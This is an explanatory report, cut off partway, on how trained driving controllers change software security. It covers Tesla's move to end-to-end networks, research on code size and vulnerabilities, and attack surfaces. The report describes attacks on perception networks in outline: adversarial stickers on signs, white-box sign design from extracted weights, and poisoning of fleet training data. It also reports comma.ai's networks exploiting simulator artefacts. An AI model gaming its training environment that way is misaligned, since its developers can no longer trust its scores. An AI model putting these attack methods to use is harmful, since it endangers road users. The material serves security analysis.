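# Security vulnerabilities of learned control systems compared with conventional software

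## From written control code to trained controllers

A control system turns measurements of a machine and its surroundings into commands that move the machine. Cars, aircraft, drones and robots depend on such systems. For decades these were written controllers, whose behavior engineers specified in source code. In a learned controller, a neural network directly determines the steering, braking, thrust or movement. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values come from training on examples.

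The change matters because security engineers built most of their methods around source code. They read it, search it for known kinds of mistake and rewrite the faulty lines. A learned controller still relies on a lot of ordinary software, but training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine how it drives. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, named this way of making programs "Software 2.0".

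### The control loop

Every controller repeats a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h may have drifted slightly to the right in its lane as it reaches a sign lowering the limit to 50. Its cameras record the lane lines and the sign. The controller calculates how far to steer left and how much to slow down, and the steering motor and brakes carry this out. The next camera frames show the car in a new position, and the cycle starts again. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that Tesla's driving software takes in a new view 36 times a second, or about once every 28 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels just under 40 centimetres between views.

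The loop can correct some errors because each action changes the next measurement. If the controller misplaces the lane line in a single frame, the car drifts very little before the controller corrects the error using the next frame. The car leaves its lane if the error lasts for a second or two.

Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, add middleware to the textbook picture of the control loop. Middleware is the software that carries sensor data to the programs that need it and determines which program runs first. Some of those programs have hard deadlines, meaning that a late answer can be catastrophic even if it is correct.

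### Three ways to build the deciding step

A written controller might keep the lane with a rule like this one:

steering angle = −(k₁ × e) − (k₂ × θ)

Here e is the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, θ is the angle at which it points away from the lane, and k₁ and k₂ are constants an engineer picks. The further right the car has drifted, the harder it steers left. A second rule eases off the accelerator if the car is over the speed limit. Anyone with the source code can find and change both rules.

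The rules need values for e, θ and the limit, and trained networks are much better than hand-written code at extracting these from camera images. A modular system therefore uses a network to find, for example, that the lane centre is 30 centimetres to the left and the sign reads 50, and written code to decide how to respond. Real systems have more stages, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a chain of perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and control. Engineers can test and replace each stage separately, but rare situations keep arising on streets, and they have to write a rule for each. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, gives the example of deciding whether to drive through a large puddle or swing briefly into an empty oncoming lane. He argues that such judgements are hard to code by hand, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end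 AI is the future of self-driving*.

An end-to-end system is one network, or several trained together, that maps sensor data such as camera pixels to driving commands such as steering and acceleration. Nothing inside it has to correspond to e or θ, and no line of code contains the number 50. If the car ignores the sign, engineers have no rule to correct, so they change the training examples or the way they score the network's driving, and train again.

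### How training sets the weights

Developers usually begin with imitation. They feed the network a recorded clip of a person driving, compare the steering it produces with what the person did, and express the difference as a single number, the loss L. For each weight w they compute how L would change if w changed slightly, and then move w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

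where η sets the size of the step. They repeat this over millions of clips. In an end-to-end system the correction passes back through the whole network, from the steering output to the layers that process raw pixels, so the network keeps whatever visual features helped it match the human drivers, whether or not an engineer would have chosen them.

In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the network drives in simulation and is rewarded for good outcomes such as wide safety margins. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this as the remedy for imitation's main weakness, which is that recordings contain few rare and dangerous events. However, the network may also exploit the simulator. Developers at comma.ai, which makes the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, write in *openpilot 0.11* that their driving networks learned to exploit artefacts of hand-coded simulators. In response, they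 trained a neural network on 2.5 million minutes of driving video to serve as the simulator.

Elon Musk's 2023 demonstration of Tesla's version 12 showed that a controller trained by imitation can copy human drivers' traffic violations. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reported that the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line. Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5 percent of human drivers come to a full stop. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system specifically to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. In a written controller, engineers would have made the equivalent change by editing a rule.

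After training, the network's weights are stored as a file of numbers, which needs conventional software, called the inference runtime, to run it. The runtime loads the network, passes it each new set of camera frames, does the arithmetic on the car's chip and outputs the result. In 2026 Tesla rewrote its runtime and the compiler that translates the network into instructions for the chip, and reported 20 percent faster reactions, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*. A bug in the runtime can corrupt the network's output even when the weights are good.

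### Tesla's move from version 11 to version 12

Tesla sells its driving software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a "Level 2" system, so the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. Version 11 was modular. Its release notes, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*, list a planner and networks that process video from several cameras. Musk said version 11's "explicit control stack" had over 300,000 lines of C++ and told viewers of the demonstration that version 12 had "basically none of that".

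Version 12 of Tesla's FSD reached customers in early 2024. Tesla wrote in the release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, that a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips now ran the city-streets driving stack, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Nebot and Berrio Perez overstate the change when they write that the network replaced the entire driving stack. For much of 2024, the same car used the learned controller on city streets and the older written code on highways. Fortune (2025) dates the highway switch to the end of September 2024, and Electrek reported that newer cars got it first. Cars with the previous generation of Tesla's computer got it with version 12.6, according to Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.25.10 (FSD 12.6)*.

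Tesla's release notes do not list the conventional code that stayed, but some of it is easy to identify. It includes the runtime, the operating system, the software that receives updates over the air, and the firmware in the steering and braking units. The notes for version 12.6 mention a "redesigned controller for smoother, more accurate tracking", so a further stage stood between the network's chosen path and the wheels, though Tesla did not specify whether engineers wrote that stage or trained it. Automatic emergency braking also remains a separate feature. *Article 39*, Tesla's dossier for European regulators, counts how often it cuts in while Full Self-Driving is engaged, which would not be possible if the two were one system. The removal of 300,000 lines does not establish whether Tesla also removed vulnerabilities.

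### Who does what in 2026

Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million miles without anyone at the wheel, uses a few large networks. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions and a slower one, built on a language model, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that proposes a path for the car. Waymo trains these parts jointly, as in an end-to-end system, but also has them produce readable lists of objects and road features. A separate validation layer in the car then checks each proposed path. In the running example, this layer should reject a path across the lane line or a speed of 60 past the sign.

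Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this checker as "AI-based", with hard limits drawn from physics and traffic law. The company does not say how much of the checker is written rules and how much is neural networks. Waymo presents it as its answer to the risks of pure end-to-end driving. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. He was talking about competitors' designs, which is a reason to treat the claim with some caution.

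The driver assistance that NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses both approaches. An end-to-end network does the core driving while what NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack" runs alongside it. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that an evaluator monitors confidence and falls back on the classical stack when confidence drops. This helps with errors the network is unsure about, but much less when the network is confidently wrong.

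Both stacks run on a large amount of ordinary software, all of which remained when the driving became learned. Turing Post lists a Linux or QNX operating system, a pipeline for sensor data, libraries that run the networks, and middleware.

The division is easiest to inspect in openpilot, whose code is public. A network sets the steering, and since 2025 a trained planner has replaced the hand-coded one. The network also predicts where the lane lines are, but openpilot only draws them on the screen and does not use them to steer. A small separate device sits between the computer and the car, and the code on it that enforces the safety limits is written in C, according to comma.ai's *openpilot Documentation*. That code decides whether control messages may pass to the car's internal network, and it must always block these messages when the driver presses the brake, according to *Understanding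 the openpilot Safety Model*. It also limits how sharply the system can act. At the maximum steering permitted, comma.ai writes in *Safety*, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways, which is meant to give an attentive driver time to react. These checks compare numbers with thresholds and contain no information about where the lane is, so a command to steer gently into oncoming traffic would pass.

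Trained controllers are also replacing written code in robots. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, writes in *Introducing Helix 02* that a network with 10 million weights replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++ for balance and whole-body movement. The network sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. A second network uses camera images and touch to give it target positions 200 times a second, and a third, slower network interprets instructions such as walking to the dishwasher. Figure doesn't describe a separate safety check in written code like the one in openpilot, though a product announcement wouldn't be expected to include that detail.

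### Defect, vulnerability, exploit

The terms "defect", "vulnerability" and "exploit" are often used loosely, but this report distinguishes between them. A defect is a mistake that makes a system behave incorrectly. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make the system violate its security or safety requirements. An exploit is the means of using a vulnerability, such as a crafted message, a program or an altered sign.

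If a programmer treats a speed limit of 30 miles per hour as 30 kilometres per hour, the car drives at 30 km/h where it could do 48. If no outsider can influence when this happens, it is a defect but not a vulnerability. Now suppose the code that receives speed limits from an online map doesn't check the length of messages, so an overlong message can overwrite other parts of memory. If an attacker can get a message to that code, the defect is a vulnerability and the overlong message is the exploit. Curran and colleagues report many conventional vulnerabilities like this in open-source driving software, arising from misuse of memory, concurrency and programming interfaces.

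The first step is already harder with a learned controller. The car that rolled through the stop sign broke the law but matched the recordings it was trained on, so whether it made a mistake depends on which standard is used. A vulnerability can also exist without any faulty line of code. If a few stickers on a speed limit sign make the network read 50 as 80, the flaw is in how the weights respond to certain patterns, and the altered sign, known as an adversarial example, is the exploit.

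### Four kinds of access

What an attacker can do depends first on what the attacker can reach.

The scene in front of the sensors is the most accessible route for an attacker, because anyone can stand by a road. Curran and colleagues collect demonstrations in which researchers misled lane detection with marks on the pavement, projected patterns onto signs and walls, or used lasers to make objects appear in lidar data or vanish from it. They also note that the researchers seldom established whether the attacks would have made the car do anything dangerous.

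The second route is through network connections: the mobile link, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, and the company servers that exchange data with the car. An attacker using this route may be on another continent and may reach many cars at once. The target is usually conventional software, because that is what handles these connections.

Access to the device means reaching the car's own computers and wiring, for example by plugging into a port or by running malicious code on board after breaking in some other way. An attacker with this access does not have to fool a camera. In one attack that Curran and colleagues describe, injected firmware altered sensor data on its way to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and caused emergency braking or a collision.

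Finally, an attacker can target the training and update process. Written controllers have a similar weakness, since someone who corrupts the source code or an update corrupts every car that installs it. With learned controllers, an attacker can also corrupt the training data or the weights. The data often comes from customers' cars. Rivian's vehicles, for example, pick out interesting events and upload them, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how the company trains on these and sends the new network back to the fleet. So in principle, someone with access only to the street could stage events that end up in the training set.

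The US standards institute, NIST, uses a somewhat different list. NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's Apostol Vassilev lists the capabilities as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and "query access", the ability to submit inputs. Holding a printed sign in front of a car's camera submits an input without a connection or password. An attacker can also learn how the network works without access to the target car. Someone who buys the same model of car and extracts the weights at home can design a sign with full knowledge of the network, which is called a white-box attack, and then only has to display it at the roadside.

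## Code size, defects and vulnerabilities in conventional software

When Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ with a neural network, it also removed every mistake in those lines. Estimating how many there were, and how many an attacker could have exploited, requires knowing how closely the number of flaws tracks the amount of code. Software engineers have studied this relationship in conventional programs since around 1970, first for defects in general and much later for vulnerabilities.

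### Defects per thousand lines

The usual measure is defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. A 20,000-line program with 60 known defects has a density of 3. Because only known defects count, a program that nobody has tested has a density of zero. yegor256's lecture slides, *Defects Density*, cite Steve McConnell's rule of thumb that delivered software has 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines.

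In 1971 Fumio Akiyama published what was probably the first attempt to predict defects from code size. He used a straight line:

D = a + b × L

Here D is the number of defects in a module, L is its length in lines, and a and b are constants estimated from finished projects. If a were 5 and b were 0.02, a 1,000-line module would have 25 defects and a 2,000-line module would have 45. The formula implies that each extra line adds the same expected number of defects, regardless of who wrote it or what it does.

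### Counting branches

A thousand lines that simply fill in a table are easier to get right than a thousand lines of nested conditions. Thomas McCabe proposed a measure of this difference in 1976. His cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a piece of code, meaning the smallest set of routes from which all the others can be put together. This ten-line function picks a speed for a car:

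```
int choose_speed(int limit, int rain, int gap) {
    int speed = limit;
    if (rain)
        speed = speed - 10;
    if (gap < 20)
        speed = speed - 10;
    if (speed < 0)
        speed = 0;
    return speed;
}
```

To compute the measure, draw each statement as a point and each possible step from one statement to the next as an arrow. The function has N = 8 points: the first assignment, three conditions, three statements that run only if a condition holds, and the return. It has E = 10 arrows, since each condition has two ways out and every other statement except the return has one. For a single function the formula is

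M = E − N + 2

which gives 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. A shortcut gives the same answer: count the two-way decisions and add one. A tester needs at least four runs to cover a full set of independent paths, though the three conditions can combine in up to eight ways.

Adding a plain assignment makes a function longer without changing its complexity, so length and complexity are separate measures in principle. In real programs they mostly rise together. Lagerström, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture Coupling and Software Vulnerabilities*, measured 16,268 files of Google's Chrome browser and found a correlation of 0.80 (1 would be perfect) between a file's length and the complexity of its most complex function.

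### Objections to the early models

By the late 1990s there were many models of this kind, and Fenton and Neil, in *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, argued that most were badly specified. One problem is that nobody knows how defects relate to failures. A defect in code that runs once a year may never cause a failure, while a similar one in a car's control loop could cause one within seconds. Another problem is that defect counts depend on how hard people look. If one module has 40 recorded defects and another has 5, the first may be worse code, or it may just have had better testers. A model based only on size or complexity can't distinguish these cases. Fenton and Neil recommended Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probable causes and effects, because they can include factors such as testing effort alongside size.

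They also criticized the "Goldilocks Conjecture", the idea that modules of some medium size have the lowest defect density. Part of the apparent evidence for it may be a result of dividing by module size. If a 100-line module and a 1,000-line module each have two defects, their densities are 20 and 2 defects per thousand lines, so the larger one looks ten times better even though size had no effect on the number of defects. *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2020) attributes this argument to Jarrett Rosenberg and points out that it implausibly assumes the number of defects in a module is unrelated to its length. Still, the example is a good reason to distrust comparisons of defect density between modules of very different sizes.

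Object-oriented programs group data and the functions that use it into classes. Researchers had proposed many measures of how complicated a class is, such as how many other classes it depends on, and several studies found more faults in classes that scored high on these measures. Class size could help explain this link, because a longer class tends to depend on more classes and also has more places for a mistake. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001), in *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics*, showed that size had a strong confounding effect, and questioned the earlier results because none had allowed for it. According to Tahir and Xiao (2021), a 2014 study by other researchers came to the same view for most of these measures.

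Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that size is not a confounder. A confounder has to come before the thing it distorts, and engineers can measure many object-oriented properties from a design, before any code is written. This is a fair point about causes, but El Emam and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether a complexity score adds any information about finished code beyond a line count.

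### Vulnerability counts in whole programs

Vulnerabilities are much rarer than defects. Shin and Williams, in *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, cite a study of five versions of Windows and two of Red Hat Linux in which vulnerabilities made up 1 to 5 percent of all faults. Ordinary use exposes most defects, but people usually find vulnerabilities only by looking for them.

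For whole programs, the number of vulnerabilities does rise with code size. In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, Doyle and Walden scanned fourteen open-source web applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia, using one version of each per week from mid-2006 to mid-2010. Their static analysis tool searched the source code for known kinds of mistake without running it. Across all versions, the number of vulnerabilities it found grew roughly in step with the number of lines of code.

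The fit was loose, however. In June 2006 the project-management program achievo had 2.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines and the photo organizer po had 202, so an estimate based only on a program's length could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Density also changed over time. The combined code of the fourteen applications grew by 73 percent in four years while the number of vulnerabilities grew by 23 percent, and the developers of the webmail program SquirrelMail steadily reduced its vulnerabilities even as they added code. Some of the tool's findings were false alarms. Many of the data points are also successive versions of the same program, so they provide less independent evidence for the straight line than the same number of unrelated programs would.

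### Picking out the vulnerable files

A harder test is to predict which files in a program are vulnerable. Researchers score such predictions by recall, the share of vulnerable files that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged files that are vulnerable. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, of which 30 are vulnerable, and a model flags 300 files, including 27 of the 30. Its recall is 27/30, or 90 percent, and its precision is 27/300, or 9 percent. Security reviewers would read about ten clean files for each vulnerable one. If they picked 300 files at random instead, they would find nine vulnerable ones on average, a precision of 3 percent.

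The numbers in this example are close to what Shin and Williams found in Firefox 2.0. Of its 11,051 files, 20 percent had at least one reported fault and 3 percent had a reported vulnerability. The median length was 363 lines for vulnerable files, 193 for faulty files and 33 for files with neither. Shin and Williams trained a model to find faulty files using size, complexity, the amount of recent change and the number of past faults. When they used the same model to find vulnerable files, it had 92 percent recall and 9 percent precision. A second model, which they trained on vulnerabilities, did about equally well after they adjusted its cut-off.

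The vulnerability model's precision was low mostly because vulnerabilities are rare. The fault model had a precision of 47 percent in finding faulty files. When Shin and Williams relabelled most of the faulty files as clean, so that faults became as rare as vulnerabilities, its precision fell sharply, to below that of the vulnerability model. So vulnerabilities in Firefox were no harder to predict than equally rare defects would have been.

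The models in that study mixed size with other information. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues separated 28 measures into three groups: complexity, which included line counts; code churn, which is how much and how often developers change a file; and developer activity, such as how many people have worked on it. They computed these measures for Firefox and for the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. For Firefox, they trained models on three past releases and predicted the next. For Linux, they had only one release, so they trained on nine tenths of the files and tested on the remaining tenth, in rotation. They counted a model as successful if it caught at least 70 percent of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging no more than 25 percent of the others.

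In both Firefox and Linux, models built on churn or developer activity passed this test in more than half of the runs. Complexity models also did so in Firefox but never passed in Linux. Precision was below 5 percent throughout, with fewer than 1.4 percent of files vulnerable in either program.

Shin and colleagues also worked out how much code a reviewer would have to read. The complexity models for Firefox caught 76 to 86 percent of the vulnerable files by flagging 22 to 34 percent of all files, but the flagged files were long and contained 74 to 85 percent of the code. Compared with choosing files at random, the reviewer would have saved at most 7 percent of the reading, and in the worst case would have had to read slightly more. Long files had more vulnerabilities mainly because they had more lines, and each line was about as risky as a line in any other file. Churn and developer activity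 metrics did better, saving 16 to 42 percent of the reading.

Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, tested size by itself. They collected 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and picked five releases about a year apart. For each release they counted the bugs of the year before and the vulnerabilities of the year after, leaving out files that had neither. They then fitted a model to one release and tried it on the next. The baseline model used nothing but the number of lines:

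| Chromium release | Files with a later vulnerability | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 (2011) | 12.8% | 29% | 35% |
| 19.0 (2012) | 4.6% | 11% | 31% |
| 27.0 (2013) | 3.6% | 11% | 32% |
| 35.0 (2014) | 1.2% | 4% | 35% |

Precision fell from 29 to 4 percent as vulnerable files became rarer at nearly the same rate. In every release, a file that the model flagged was between two and a little over three times as likely to be vulnerable as the average file. The ratio in Shin and Williams's Firefox study was just under three. Ranking files by size alone placed a randomly chosen vulnerable file above a randomly chosen other file 66 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

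When Camilo and colleagues gave the model each file's number of earlier bugs as well as its length, the model's ranking barely changed in three releases and got worse in the fourth. Adding earlier security bugs helped more, raising the figure for release 35.0 from 66.5 to 75 percent. The researchers also considered a hypothetical audit with time for only 20 files. Choosing the 20 with the highest defect density would have uncovered at most 1.4 percent of future vulnerabilities, while a perfect choice would have uncovered 12 percent on average. None of the 20 files with the most vulnerabilities per line were among the 20 with the most bugs per line.

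This result is compatible with the Firefox comparison, where 80 percent of the vulnerable files also had faults and a fault model found nearly all of them. The Firefox model flagged a third of all files, while the Chromium audit covered only 20 files. Ranking by density also puts short files with a few bugs at the top. Bugs and vulnerabilities therefore occur in the same broad part of a program, but the files that rank worst for bugs are seldom those that rank worst for vulnerabilities.

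In 2016, Lagerström and colleagues linked 185 vulnerabilities in Chrome to 290 files. Whether a file was vulnerable had a correlation of 0.135 with its length, 0.110 with its cyclomatic complexity and 0.180 with its churn. These correlations are small by ordinary standards, though the researchers describe them as "both strong and significant". With 16,268 files, even a weak correlation is statistically significant. However, because under 2 percent of the files are vulnerable, the coefficient for length could not come close to 1 even if the vulnerable files were exactly the longest ones.

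### Why Windows Vista gave the opposite pattern

In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams studied Windows Vista's binaries, the compiled programs and libraries that make up the system. Vista has more than 40 million lines of code, and they had access to its source code and internal records. The public database listed 66 vulnerabilities for Vista as of April 2009. The number of vulnerabilities in a binary had a correlation of 0.281 with its total lines of code and 0.276 with its total complexity. The highest correlation, 0.292, was with the number of times engineers had edited the binary.

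They then trained models on two thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, using 100 random splits. The best median precision was 67 percent, far higher than any for Firefox, meaning that about two thirds of the binaries the model flagged were vulnerable. The best median recall, from a different model, was only about 20 percent, so even that model missed about four out of five vulnerable binaries.

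Much of the contrast with Firefox probably comes from how the researchers set up their models. Both Firefox studies discarded most of the clean files before training so that half of the examples were vulnerable, which makes a model flag files more readily. Zimmermann and colleagues kept vulnerable binaries as rare in training as they were in Windows, and their model flagged a binary only if it estimated the chance of a vulnerability at 50 percent or more. Lowering that cut-off would raise recall but reduce precision. No model in either group of studies scored well on both measures.

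When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced size and complexity with data on which other binaries each binary used, the model's recall doubled to 40 percent, with precision at 60 percent. They explain that these links, unlike a line count, reveal what a binary is for. For example, programs that connect to the internet rely on the same networking libraries, and attackers can reach those programs.

### A much better result in 2026

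Diouf, Toe and colleagues (2026) report far higher scores in *Predicting Software Security Bugs Using Machine Learning and Quality Metrics*. They started from the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, which links security flaws to the code changes that fixed them, and gathered 7,685 security bugs from seven sources, including the main package collections for Python, JavaScript and Java. After filtering out trivial edits, they labelled every source file that a fix had altered as buggy and used the other files in the same project as clean examples. This gave them 338,442 file records, 9.8 percent of them buggy, with 25 measures of size and structure for each.

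Buggy files were again larger than clean ones, with a median of 54 executable statements compared with 16. Their total cyclomatic complexity was also higher, at 24 compared with 8. The best model, trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones, had a recall of 82 percent and a precision of 95 percent.

Those numbers may overstate how well size and structure predict vulnerable files in everyday use. Buggy files made up almost a tenth of the data, several times their share in Firefox or the later Chromium releases, which makes high precision easier to reach. The same file can also appear in more than one version. Diouf and colleagues removed identical copies, but a file that changed by a few lines between two fixes could be in both the training and test data, and a model could score well by recognising it. Finally, a fix often touches files that were not at fault. The researchers checked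 a sample of 769 cases and found that 94 percent were clearly security fixes, but this is better evidence about the fixes than about each file they altered. The difference in size between buggy and clean files is believable and agrees with the earlier work. The 95 percent precision still needs to be tested again on complete programs, with vulnerabilities as rare as they normally are and no file in both the training and test data.

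### Attack surface

Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that better predictions would need measures of how exposed a program is, such as its attack surface. An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can put data into a system, take data out or change its behavior. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a way to measure it, and in 2006 they and two colleagues used an early version to compare two file-transfer servers.

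Their metric covers three kinds of resource. M is the set of methods, or functions, that receive data from outside the system or send data out. C is the set of channels by which an attacker can connect, such as a network socket. I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files, that both the attacker and the system can read or write. For each resource r, the analyst estimates the damage potential d(r), the harm an attacker could do with it, and the effort e(r) needed to get access to it. A function that runs with full control of the machine has a high damage potential, and one that only an administrator can call requires a lot of effort. The attack surface measurement is three sums of damage divided by effort:

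⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩

with the sums running over all m in M, c in C and i in I.

Take the program from the previous section that downloads speed limits from an online map. Suppose it has two exposed functions, one connection and one file, with these invented weights:

| Resource | Kind | Damage | Effort | Damage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive speed limits, no login needed | method | 5 | 1 | 5 |
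| Send error log, login needed | method | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mobile connection | channel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored map file, writable by any program | data | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The measurement is ⟨6, 1, 2⟩. If engineers require the map server to prove its identity before the first function accepts anything, and this raises the effort from 1 to 5, that function contributes 1 instead of 5. The measurement falls to ⟨2, 1, 2⟩, although the change probably added a few hundred lines of code. If they instead doubled the length of the receiving function without adding a new way in, the measurement would stay at ⟨6, 1, 2⟩, even though the extra lines might contain a new flaw.

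A large attack surface therefore gives an attacker more, or easier, opportunities to use whatever vulnerabilities exist, but it doesn't mean that the program has many. The result also depends on the weights. An analyst who rated the damage from the first function at 10 instead of 5 would get ⟨11, 1, 2⟩ for the same program, so the metric is more useful for comparing two versions of one system, with the same weights, than for comparing a car with a web server.

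### The same number of lines in another language

Line counts don't account for the programming language, and some languages make certain vulnerabilities very hard to write. The map program's flaw allowed an overlong message to overwrite other parts of memory. In C or C++, the programmer has to check the length, and one missed check is enough to create this flaw. In Rust, a newer language for the same low-level work, the program checks every access to a list of known length and stops if the position is outside the list. The Rust compiler also rejects code that might use a piece of memory after releasing it. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

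Google has been writing much of the new low-level code in Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. In late 2025 it reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities per line were orders of magnitude less common in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. Part of the gap may exist because researchers and attackers have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, and because the languages aren't used for identical jobs within Android. But a difference this large is hard to explain by age alone, and the Rust compiler's rules against memory errors are a direct reason to expect it.

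The advantage of memory-safe languages such as Rust applies only to memory errors. A Rust programmer can still confuse miles with kilometres, write code that accepts a map from the wrong server, or leave a password in a file. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur, can rule out more kinds of flaw than a language can, but only those the proof covers.

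Diouf and colleagues also found signs that programming language matters. A file's extension, which indicates its language, was one of only six measures that ranked among the most informative under all five of their methods. Their data can't show whether this reflects the language itself, the habits of the people who use it, or how carefully each community reports its flaws.

### What 300,000 lines might have contained

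A program's size predicts how many vulnerabilities it has moderately well, but it is a poor predictor of which files contain them. Even estimates of the total are imprecise. For Tesla's 300,000 lines, McConnell's range of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines gives between 300 and 7,500 defects. If 1 to 5 percent of those were vulnerabilities, as in the Windows and Red Hat figures, the code had between 3 and 375 vulnerabilities. The true number could lie outside even this range, since carmakers test control code differently from desktop software and Tesla has not published defect counts.

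Given the estimate, Tesla probably deleted some vulnerabilities along with the code, but they may not have been easy for an attacker to reach. Planning and control code normally gets its input from other programs in the car rather than directly from the network. By Manadhata and Wing's metric, deleting it would leave the mobile connection, the update service and the code that reads their messages as exposed as before.

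## Three views of what a trained controller does to security

When Tesla deleted its planning and control code, it removed whatever flaws that code contained, but the network that replaced it may have flaws of its own, and attackers may not need either kind. People who write about machine learning and security tend to stress one of these points over the others. Some infer that a network is safer because there is less code to get wrong. Others argue that networks have a kind of flaw that code lacks and that engineers can't patch. A third group expects attackers to keep breaking in through ordinary software, whether code or a network drives the car. Most of these arguments were first made about image classifiers or spam filters, which affects how well they apply to cars.

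### Replacing code with a network removes flaws

This view draws on Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He compared training a network to compiling a program. In this analogy, the dataset of desired behavior is most of the source code, and the trained network is the compiled program.

He thought the result was a better kind of program in several ways, starting with how little variety it contains. A typical network mostly repeats two operations, multiplying by a table of weights and replacing negative results with zero. One layer computes

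y = max(0, W × x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b a list of constants and y the list of outputs passed to the next layer. Take a single output with weights 2 and 5 and a constant of −0.6. If the inputs are the car's distance from the lane centre, 0.3, and its angle, 0.1, the sum is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6, so the output is 0.5. If both inputs are zero, the sum is −0.6 and the output is 0. A real controller does this millions of times per camera frame, starting from pixels.

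A large C++ program uses a much wider range of instructions than a neural network does, in many more combinations. Engineers have to write and check only a few routines for a network, such as matrix multiplication, and every network that uses those routines benefits. Karpathy concluded that correctness and performance are much easier to guarantee for networks.

His next point was that a trained network has a constant running time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs needs 500,000 multiplications whether the road is empty or crowded. Hand-written code takes different paths through its conditions and loops, and some of those paths may be slow or never end. A predictable running time is an advantage for a controller that has to answer every 28 milliseconds. Language models, which some driving systems now include, lack this advantage because they take longer when they write a longer answer.

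Memory use is constant too. The network doesn't allocate or free memory as it runs, so it can't leak memory the way a badly written program can.

These are engineering benefits, and security is not among them. Karpathy also named adversarial examples as a limitation of networks, along with the difficulty of telling how they work and their tendency to fail silently, for instance by picking up biases from the training data. To get from his list to a conclusion about security, someone has to add several steps:

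1. Written code contains vulnerabilities, and a program with more code usually has more of them.
2. Replacing the code with a network deletes those vulnerabilities.
3. The network's arithmetic leaves little room for the commonest kinds. A camera frame always has the same number of pixels, so there is no overlong message to overflow memory, and no unusual input can trap the program in an endless loop.
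4. The few routines that remain are small enough to test thoroughly or prove correct.

Developers have plenty of experience to support the second step. In a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy recalled that Tesla's Autopilot had "a ton of C++ code" when he worked on it, and that engineers deleted it as the network grew and took over its functions. According to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, said that a system with many complicated subsystems usually needs a lot of complicated code to connect them, and that a single trained network can replace much of that code with data and simple algorithms. Vulnerabilities could plausibly arise in this connecting code, since each program has to make assumptions about what the others will send.

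Few people draw the security conclusion outright, but a post on CodeProject, a website for programmers, comes close. It argues that attackers usually plant their own instructions in existing software, and that this "will not work on neural networks" because a network is a mass of numbers that no human understands well enough to alter for a chosen malicious purpose. The post accepts that attackers can damage networks by other means.

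The argument's weak point is the meaning of "correct" in its fourth step. Suppose engineers prove that their matrix multiplication never makes an error. A network could still read a stickered 50 sign as 80 while computing exactly what its weights determine, and the car would speed up. The proof rules out software crashes and memory errors in that routine, but it doesn't show that the car drives safely.

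Opacity also has disadvantages. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Elluswamy said Tesla used to prefer modular code because it was "so much easier to debug". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes AI driving systems as more complex than earlier systems, with possible risks to safety and cybersecurity. The Centre and Karpathy can both be right, because the operations in a network are simple but millions of them together produce complex behavior.

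### Networks bring flaws that engineers cannot patch one at a time

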